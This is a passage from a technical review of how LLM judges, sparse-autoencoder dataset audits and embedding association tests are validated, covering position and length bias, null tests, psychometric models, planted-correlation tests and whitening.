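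If extra judges add so little, a team can exclude the judges from both candidates' families in each comparison without losing much. By Kohli's formula, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and seven to 2.1. Excluding these judges removes the known family ties, but not preference leakage through undisclosed training data, and the remaining judges can still all be wrong on the same item. On the 319 items where Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

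## Repeat tests and blank tests of judges

A laboratory without a trusted weight can still test a new scale by weighing the same bag several times and by reading the display with nothing on the pan. The kitchen scale that reads 2 kg too high would pass the first test but fail the second, because it would show 2 kg when empty. A scale that adds 20% to every weight would pass both.

The simplest repeat test sends a judge the same prompt again. Stricter versions change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the instructions. In a blank test, the judge compares two identical answers, or two empty ones, so the only right verdict is a tie. None of these tests needs human labels, so they are cheap to run.

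### Running the judge again

A repeat test works only if the judge runs again each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent every request three times, but the service relaying the requests had stored earlier replies and at first returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats. If Anand had not logged an identifier for each response, the judges would have appeared to have no random error.

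*Reliability without Validity* reports repeat tests with this kind of storage switched off. The full study covered 21 judges from nine providers, which made about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They ran at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness) and with any built-in reasoning suppressed. The test items came from three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items with objectively correct answers from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from RewardBench.

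The main measure of agreement is Cohen's κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement with the human or reference labels and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. Position bias in this table is the distance between 50% and the share of MT-Bench comparisons won by the first answer, with every pair shown in both orders:

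| Judge | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Position bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 19.2 points |

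Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge's success at predicting people's preferences is weak evidence that it can spot a wrong answer.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, about 34 to 41 points above κ. The paper attributes this gap to the correction for chance, but that can't account for all of it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77, not 0.51. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while κ seems to include them.

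Qwen 3 8B shows that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Its test–retest reliability, which measures how well verdicts match across repeated runs, was 0.992, the highest in the study. But it chose the answer in one position in 69% of its MT-Bench comparisons, whereas a judge that ignored position would have split them evenly. On JudgeBench it agreed with the correct answer only 64.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller but still substantial position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run, but its chance-corrected agreement (κ) would be zero.

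Consistency also depends on the material. Across the 16 judges in the repeat tests, swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The share rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Comparing an answer with itself

The small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness is called *dark current*. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current: Stratified Null and Utility Tests for LLM Judge Reliability*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) use the term for a judge's preference for one of two identical answers. They check for this preference with a *null test*. A judge could pass by calling every pair a tie, so they add a *utility test* of whether it picks the better of two different answers.

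For the main study they took 102 questions from RewardBench 2. Each judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with a copy of itself, then with a rejected answer of similar length. To pass the null test, a judge had to make so few false choices that a true rate of 5% or more was unlikely. To pass the utility test, the lower 95% bound on its success rate had to reach 75%. Each judge worked under a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Usami and colleagues later ran the same questions on Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

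| Judge | Prompt | False choices between copies | Better answer chosen | Null test | Utility test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | pass | pass |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | pass | miss |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | pass | pass |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | pass | miss |
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 0 of 102 | 90.7% | pass | pass |
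| Qwen3.8 | strict | 0 of 102 | 89.7% | pass | pass |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | miss | pass |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | pass | pass |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5's ties on the 204 utility comparisons rose from 1 to 67, and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Whether that is worse depends on the use, because a tie does little harm if a person then looks at the pair, but a lot if the program must pick a winner. Two of the misses are narrow. The lower bound for Qwen3.6 was 74.5%, half a point below the required 75%. gpt-oss made two false choices in 102, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere up to 6%, so it may well be under the limit.

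A judge can pass both tests overall and still do poorly on one type of question. On 485 further questions, Qwen3.5-35B never preferred one of two identical answers, and under the strict prompt it picked the better answer 79.7% of the time. But on questions that tested precise instruction-following, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%).

A null test with identical answers can also miss position bias. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts. They then gave it 60 pairs of different answers that met the same number of requirements, showing each pair in both orders, and it chose the same position both times for 58 pairs. A judge can apparently recognize identical texts and still choose by position between different texts of similar quality.

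Tests with empty answers measure something different from tests with identical texts. The same Llama model stated a preference on all 40 calls with two empty answers and all 40 with two blank ones. Pooling these calls with the identical texts would give a false-choice rate of 67%, but each set of 40 repeated a single prompt, so the 80 calls are closer to two observations. The results still matter to a team whose system sometimes produces an empty answer. Usami and colleagues also cite attacks with "null models", which return the same text for every question and have achieved high win rates by exploiting quirks of the judge.

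*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two general requirements for a valid judge: it must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the judged quality unchanged, and it must change its verdict when a minimal edit alters that quality. Repeat tests and blank tests check only the first requirement.

### Position bias and swapped orders

How much a judge favors one position depends on both the judge and the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. It chose the later summary both times in 794 of those pairs and the earlier one both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs, with 68 favoring the later position and 38 the earlier. But *Reliability without Validity* found a position bias of only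 4.1 points for Haiku on MT-Bench, so a low figure from one task and prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict more than the differences that people want to measure. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline and found that the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. The advantage varied between systems, up to 25 points, so showing every system first would not make the comparison fair.

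The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and average the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *OSCAR* to explain what this does. The probability that the judge picks the first answer is σ(γx + β), where x is how much better the first answer is, γ is how strongly the judge responds to quality, β is its bias toward the first position, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

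Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, which makes β about 2.2. Each answer then wins 90% of the time in one order and 10% in the other, an average of 50%, so the bias toward the first answer cancels. Now suppose one answer is better, and an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time (γx = 1). The biased judge chooses it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the better answer's lead over an even split shrinks from 23 points to 10. The lead shrinks because in most pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, which gives a tie even if the judge slightly prefers one answer.

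Liu and colleagues show that when two answers are nearly equal in quality, the measured response to quality is multiplied by 1 − D². D is how much more often the judge picks the first position than the second when the answers are equally good. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. When they refitted 15 real judges on new questions, the loss from ignoring position closely matched this prediction. Averaging the two orders left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of its corrected response to quality, but the median for the 15 judges was 93%, so the loss is small for most of them.

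With one judge, the shrinkage, like a low J, makes leads look too small without changing the order of the systems. The shrinkage does more harm when a team weights several judges by how well they seem to separate good answers from bad ones, because a judge with a strong lean then gets too little weight. Liu and colleagues instead fit a separate β for each judge. On MT-Bench, this moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1, in line with the human votes. Fitting β restores the scale but not the lost precision. On close pairs, the judge in the example would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts as an unbiased one.

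In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points on LLMBar, a benchmark with misleadingly attractive wrong answers, but raised the accuracy of one of the Gemini models by 4.7 points on MT-Bench. The drop may have occurred because every contradiction becomes a tie, and a tie counts as a mistake when one answer is definitely right.

Order can also bias a judge that scores a single answer, because the possible scores are listed in an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the descriptions of the five scores in a rubric. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score listed too often and Gemma 3 27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B chose nearly evenly across positions. Balancing the arrangements improved the match with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and never detectably worsened the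 match.

### Correcting for length

Length is a harder influence quantity to deal with than order, which a team can test by swapping two unchanged answers. Lengthening an answer changes it, and the longer version may really be better.

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length could easily change the score. The baseline model scored 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when prompted to be concise and rose to 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

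Their correction is a regression on the judge's verdicts. The log-odds that the model beats the baseline are the sum of three terms:

- a term for the difference between the two models,
- a length term φ · tanh(ΔL/s), where ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation and φ is a fitted weight, and
- a term for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline.

The tanh function levels off, so extra length counts for less and less. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities. For example, if a model is as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1, the length term is 0.76 and the model wins 68% of the time, compared with 50% when the term is set to zero.

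After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

An engineer makes a similar correction when converting the length of a warm steel rod to its length at a standard temperature, but knows from separate experiments how much steel expands. Dubois and colleagues estimate φ from the same verdicts they want to correct, so it also absorbs any real advantage of longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the effect of correcting for length depends on whether length is related to quality. On one misleading part of LLMBar, where length was irrelevant to quality, a correction for length and format raised agreement with the right answers from 0.58 to 0.86, though it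 used the right answers to fit its weights. On SummEval, length is a real sign of quality, so removing its effect would remove some of the quality the judge is meant to measure.

The direction of the bias varies between judges. When *Judging the Judges* expanded answers, Llama and the two Gemini models leaned toward the longer version, Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A correction fitted to one judge could therefore increase another's bias.

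*Reliability without Validity* suggests that length bias has mostly gone, since the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, given that Chen and colleagues found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that simple models reading only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. If length is part of that surface form, judges that agree with most of those votes should show some correlation with length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed, harmless string and still found some length bias, though less in better judges. Its measure of the bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

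### What test theory adds

Examiners have long had to compare marks from strict and lenient markers, and psychometrics, the theory of mental and educational testing, has models for this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one of them, the *many-facet Rasch model*, to 1,600 SummEval summaries. For summary i, rater r, criterion d and score c, it assumes

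log[P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c,

where θᵢ is the quality of the summary, ρᵣ the severity of the rater, δ_d the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ_c the difficulty of the step from score c to c + 1. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater with severity 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, while a rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to eight human raters and 17 small open-weight judges. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37, or 0.69 with just the expert raters and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters. Even for this subset, the human raters' deviations from the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judges' deviations. The judges had more trouble than people assessing whether a summary was consistent with its article, and less trouble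 assessing whether it was coherent. A team that sends only the judges' uncertain cases to human raters may therefore be sending the wrong ones. The model also measures severity only relative to the other raters, so if all the judges are too lenient, their shared leniency inflates the quality estimates.

This model belongs to a wider family called *item response theory*. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used item response theory to test the wording of prompts. They added typos, inserted line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms, and treated each version of the prompt as a separate exam question about the same texts. Each version had its own thresholds between scores and its own estimate of how well it separated good texts from bad ones. Their consistency measure compares, across versions, how widely quality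 varies among texts with the same score. They count a variation of up to 10% as acceptable. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o varied by 6% and GPT-4o-mini by 60%, and none of the seven judges passed on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally helped. The measure would miss a new wording that raised every score by one point, because the same texts would still share a score. The fitted thresholds would show the shift, though.

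*Generalizability theory* splits the variation in scores into components, which tells a team what to collect more of. Anand's components include real differences between systems, σ_s², and a system-by-judge component, σ_sj², which is large when judges disagree about which systems are better (family preference would be one cause). With a single judge, adding questions averages out most of the error but never σ_sj². The reliability, meaning the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences, therefore cannot exceed

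σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

This ceiling was 0.798 when six current judges gave scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions. One judge could not reach the conventional target of 0.8 with any number of questions, but five judges could reach it with 30. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when the judges compared pairs in both orders, though that estimate is based on only 11 systems.

In this theory, "real" means only that the judges agree, so errors they share count as signal. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses ratings of language learners' responses as its example. If all the models preferred long responses, that shared preference would make the ratings look more reliable.

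### Three statistics that describe the test, not the judge

Some reliability statistics from classical test theory need neither human labels nor repeated runs, which makes them tempting. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on science answers built so that the right verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from Haiku's verdicts and once from the correct ones:

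| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ), pass marks from 4 to 7 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, same pass marks | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1.00 |

KR-20 measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It is K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s²), where K is the number of points, pᵢ the share of answers that meet point i, and s² the variance of the total scores. If the answers are all of similar quality, s² is small and KR-20 is low however good the judge is. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. KR-20 can even rise when a judge repeats a mistake across several points of the same answer.

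Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it can be far below 1 for a judge that never errs. It can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass/fail decision because it depends on a pass mark and lies between 0 and 1. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and counts a decision as correct only if it matches the result on the whole set. The luck of which ten points are on the checklist therefore counts as error, even if the judge marks all ten correctly.

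Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts, if a team has them, and reporting the judge's error rates directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores passes too many answers. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from 5 of the 130 checklist lines, so the team can see which lines to rewrite.

Zhu makes a related criticism of Choi and colleagues, who take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Their measure of reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. When they asked seven judges whether replies in a dialogue were understandable, a yes-or-no question, all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had little variation to detect.

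## Tests of model representations on data with known properties

To test whether an instrument can find a property that is present, researchers need data whose properties they already know, either because someone has labelled the texts or because the researchers planted the property themselves. Repeat tests and blank tests can expose some errors, but they can't show that the instrument would find such a property. Jiang and colleagues ran several tests with known data on their sparse autoencoder (SAE), the network that turns a reader model's activations into tens of thousands of named features.

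### Auditing a dataset through a reader model

The auditor runs each document through the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which features are active anywhere in it. The auditor then calculates the share of each dataset's documents in which each feature is active, subtracts one dataset's shares from the other's, and reads the names of the features with the largest differences.

If a feature named "mentions of dogs" is present in 80 of 1,000 documents in one dataset and 30 of 1,000 in the other, the difference is 5 percentage points. A judge would find this difference only if someone thought to ask about dogs, whereas the SAE checks all its features at once. The main weakness is that the auditor reads the feature's name, which may not accurately describe the activations the SAE counts. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that SAEs are best used to discover unknown patterns, distinguishes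 a feature, which is an activation, from a concept, which is a description in words.

### Differences and correlations with known answers

Jiang and colleagues first tried to recover known differences. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of films outside it, and chatbot answers in a particular tone with ordinary answers. GPT-5 then scored how well the names of the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

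GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when it was shown both sets of texts and asked for the main difference. For differences this obvious, asking a model directly worked better on genres and about as well on tones, although GPT-5 graded its own descriptions, which may have raised its scores.

The reference labels were also imperfect. One of the features for the "organized" tone, "Q/A transition points in educational content", scored only 0.5. But the prompt for that tone had told the model to write its answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature described the texts more precisely than the label did.

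In the second, harder test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 model-written texts among 990 from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code and academic papers. The task was to notice that two properties went together in the planted texts. In one version the texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, in another they explained baseball rules in slang, and in a third they gave conservative economic opinions in academic prose.

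They scored each pair of features by normalized pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j)),

where P(i) is the share of documents containing feature i and P(i, j) the share containing both. It is 0 if the features occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose a Croatian feature is present in 10 of the 1,000 texts and an emoji feature in 12, including those 10. The two occur together 83 times as often as chance predicts, and the score is 0.96. Jiang and colleagues then looked for pairs with a high score whose names had dissimilar meanings, because a link between "dog" and "pet" would surprise nobody.

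The SAE recovered all the planted correlations. A prompted model, asked to read the texts and list up to ten correlations, found them unreliably, and merely shuffling the texts could change whether it did. In a larger version with 10,000 texts, the prompted model read ten batches of 1,000. These are the numbers of batches, out of ten, in which it found each correlation:

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
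| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the SAE. The prompted model had to place a planted correlation among its ten suggestions, while the SAE produced a longer list that the researchers searched for keywords, accepting "Russian" or "Slavic" in place of "Croatian". An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to read the list instead. The 61,521 named features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some manual work remains even after filtering. The prompted model was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, their default, and a stronger model from 2026 might do better.

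The planted properties also suited the score because they were rare in the other texts. If emojis had appeared in 100 of the 1,000 texts, including all 10 Croatian ones, the score would have been only 0.5, below the 0.8 cutoff that Jiang and colleagues used in the larger version. The test is therefore good evidence that the method finds links between two rare properties, but weaker evidence that it finds links between a rare property and a common one.

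### A phrase in Tulu-3's training data

The most convincing result came from real data. Tulu-3 is an open model made by training Llama 3.1 8B further on a published collection of prompts and answers. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of these examples for features of the prompts that correlated with features of the answers. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts correlated with features for hope in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". This correlation was not among the 100 that a prompted model had proposed for the same data.

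To check whether Tulu-3 had learned to write the phrase, they generated new problems that varied in subject, number of parts and whether a character appeared. Tulu-3 wrote the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and a character, and sometimes even for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never wrote the phrase. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training answers. It is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers intended Tulu-3 to learn it.

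This finding no longer depends on the SAE, because anyone can search the training data for those five words and count how often Tulu-3 writes them. A badly named feature could have misled the researchers, but Tulu-3 would write the phrase whatever the feature was called.

### What the instrument can hide

Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. The SAE with about 65,000 features recovered some of the correlations, with much more noise. The one with about 16,000 recovered none, probably because it often lacked the necessary features. For example, it had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its name. Someone using this SAE to audit an unfamiliar dataset would have missed correlations like these and had no way of knowing it.

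An SAE's training data influence which features it has. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says the company trained an earlier version of its Llama SAE on chatbot conversations because it wanted to steer a chatbot by turning features up or down, and SAEs trained on web text did not transfer as well to chat. A mixture of chat and web text gave a wider range of features, but more of them rarely or never activated. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) adds that steering benefits from smaller SAEs, while classifying text probably benefits from larger ones. An SAE designed for steering, as Goodfire's was, is therefore probably less suited to measuring text.

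Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used the SAE as a search tool. The SAE was good at finding texts that have a property rather than texts that discuss it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". But the SAE worked better on chatbot answers, reasoning traces and the Pile than on the other collections, which included biology abstracts and short stories.

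In another test, the existing feature names fitted chatbot answers, biology abstracts and the Pile about equally well, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the features are fairly robust. However, they sampled only features that were active in more than 10% of the documents, so the sample excluded any feature that the SAE never learned or that fails to activate on unfamiliar text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a reason for more caution. He derives mathematical conditions that the features of an optimal SAE must satisfy. Real SAEs meet these conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail to meet them as the test data become less similar to it.

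Goodfire has confirmed that it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. McGrath and colleagues put the share removed, including "dead" features that never activate, at about 3.5% for the 70B SAE and 30% for the smaller 8B SAE. For the 70B SAE, that is about 2,300 features. Jiang and colleagues had no names for 4,015 of its features, so the removals can explain little more than half of the missing names.

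Goodfire has since withdrawn the service through which users accessed the features, but it released the SAEs for download in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Researchers can therefore still repeat an audit, perhaps with fewer gaps. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a feature from the 70B SAE under the name "provide harmful output".

The filter for surprising pairs may also hide biases that an auditor wants to find. It uses an embedding model to measure how similar two feature names are, and that model may have learned stereotypes. If the model places "immigrants" close to "crime", the filter will discard a correlation between the two as obvious. The filter doesn't remove every such pair, since Jiang and colleagues did find offensive language occurring with race and religion in internet comments. They could test for the problem by planting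 a familiar stereotype in place of Croatian emojis.

### What the instrument can invent

An SAE can also show a difference that doesn't exist. One cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Training penalizes an SAE for using many features at once. To represent the word "poodle", it could activate one feature for dogs and another for poodles, but a single feature that covers both incurs a smaller penalty. The dog feature then doesn't activate on poodles. Suppose two datasets each contain 100 documents about dogs, and 60 of those in the second dataset mention only poodles. The dog feature activates on 100 documents in the first dataset and 40 in the second, so the first seems to contain far more about dogs. Dorrell argues that the training objective itself produces absorption, so absorption doesn't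 necessarily indicate anything odd in the reader model.

A wrong name for a feature can turn a real difference into a false finding. Goodfire had Claude name the features of its earlier SAE by looking for what their activating examples had in common. This often failed for features that activate on punctuation or special formatting tokens, because Claude tended to name the punctuation mark even though the feature carried information about the surrounding text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a deeper problem. Several features may together represent one continuous range of meanings, so someone who examines them one at a time may find no meaning or see a false one.

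Training the same SAE twice on the same data and model might also produce different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* points out that both sets may be valid ways of dividing up the same meanings. Still, a difference that appears with only one of the two SAEs deserves suspicion.

Jiang and colleagues guard against false findings by having a language model check them. When they compared chatbots, they renamed the top 200 features, had a model summarize them as hypotheses, and had a judge decide whether each answer fitted each hypothesis. This check catches many bad names. But they used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of these steps, so if Gemini misapplies the term "dismissive", the name and the check can both be wrong in the same way.

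Chance can also produce differences. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found a difference of more than one percentage point. For a property found in 5% of answers, two samples of 1,000 typically differ by about that much by chance. They also checked the hypotheses on the same answers they had used to choose them, so a chance difference would pass the check. The largest differences they report, of 20 to 50 points, are too big to be explained by chance, but one for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 1.2 points. Checking the hypotheses on new answers would solve this problem.

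Even a large, real difference between models can have a mundane cause. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had corrupted characters in its answers 35 percentage points more often than the next model, but that may well be because of how someone saved the answers rather than anything the model does.

### Association tests on embeddings

The dimensions of an ordinary embedding have no names, so researchers give them meaning by comparing words. The standard method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from 2017. It takes two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w it calculates

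s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words.

The effect size d is the average of s for the flower words minus the average for the insect words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. To test significance, researchers repeatedly split the target words into two random groups and count how often the difference in average s is larger than the one between flowers and insects.

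The test assumes that cosine similarity reflects meaning, but many embeddings are *anisotropic*, meaning their vectors crowd into a few directions. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the average cosine between two random vectors is 0.997, so nearly all vectors look almost identical. Anisotropy distorts d when the dominant directions affect some words more than others. If it shrank all differences equally, d would not change, because its formula divides by the standard deviation.

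Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, how common the word is and how pleasant it is, both measured from the average. Flowers are at (−3, 1), pleasant words at (3, 1) and unpleasant words at (−3, −1). The cosine of flowers with pleasant words is −0.8, and with unpleasant words it is 0.8. By this measure flowers appear unpleasant because they and the unpleasant words are both rare.

*Whitening* rescales the space so that every direction has the same spread. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 6 across the vocabulary and the second has 1, whitening divides the first by 6. Flowers move to (−0.5, 1), and their cosines become 0.6 with pleasant words and −0.6 with unpleasant ones. In general, the new vector is z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. This matrix gives how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary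 together.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten standard association tests on seven embedding models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 22 changed significance. Twelve significant associations disappeared and ten new ones emerged. The last column below shows how well cosine similarity matched people's ratings of how related two words are, as a rank correlation:

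| Model | Average cosine of random vectors | Tests that changed significance | Match with human ratings, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 0.26, 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 of 10 | 0.45, 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 of 10 | 0.56, 0.66 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 of 10 | 0.54, 0.53 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 of 10 | 0.72, 0.73 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 of 10 | 0.48, 0.59 |
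| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 of 10 | 0.69, 0.66 |

Ono and colleagues call whitening a calibration, but in metrology it is an adjustment because it uses no reference. The human ratings are a partial reference, and GPT-2 matches them much better after whitening. For word2vec, however, whitening changed the results of three tests and made the match with human ratings slightly worse.

Two of the ten tests have answers that hardly anyone disputes: flowers are more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. On the second test, whitening revealed the expected association in GPT-2, changing the effect from −0.87, which would mean weapons were more pleasant, to +1.05. But whitening can also nearly erase a real association. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, it reduced the effect on the same test from 1.47 to 0.15.

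This makes the results on race hard to interpret. Eight of the twelve associations that disappeared came from tests of whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. Whitening may have removed either an artefact or part of the bias that the tests are meant to detect. Ono and colleagues warn against citing these cases as evidence that models are less biased, and recommend reporting both readings. They estimated μ and Σ only from a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the result may depend on that choice.

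### The case for older embeddings

Whitening may not remove the sensitivity of contextual embeddings to word frequency, capital letters and punctuation, because it equalizes the spread of all directions without identifying which ones carry meaning. Plisiecki proposes measuring this sensitivity by comparing the similarity of texts that differ only on the surface with the similarity of texts that look alike but mean different things. For example, a good embedding space for measurement should place "The dog bit the man." closer to "the dog bit the man" than to "The man bit the dog."

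Plisiecki argues that older static embeddings remain attractive for social science. They leave out much of the variation due to position in the sentence, punctuation and capital letters. A researcher can average the positions of a list of words to represent a concept, draw a line from "poor" to "rich", and see which words lie near each end. That makes it fairly easy to notice when a supposed measure of wealth is measuring something else, such as formality.

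However, static embeddings merge a word's different senses, and the words nearest to a given word can change with the training method or the language. They also have some of the other problems. Four of the twelve associations that disappeared under whitening came from static embeddings, as did the false gender bias in the shuffled Wikipedia experiment. Static embeddings are easier to inspect, which is a good reason to use them in studies of single words, but researchers still have to inspect them.

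### A protocol for validating embedding measures

If unlabelled text can't identify which direction in an embedding represents hostility or novelty, researchers need other evidence that a measure works. Li and colleagues propose a *Construct Validity Protocol* with three phases. First, the researchers define what they want to measure, list the nuisances that might interfere, and ask experts to examine the scores of some agreed high, low and borderline examples. Second, they design the measure to reduce the influence of the nuisances. Third, they publish the results of up to five tests:

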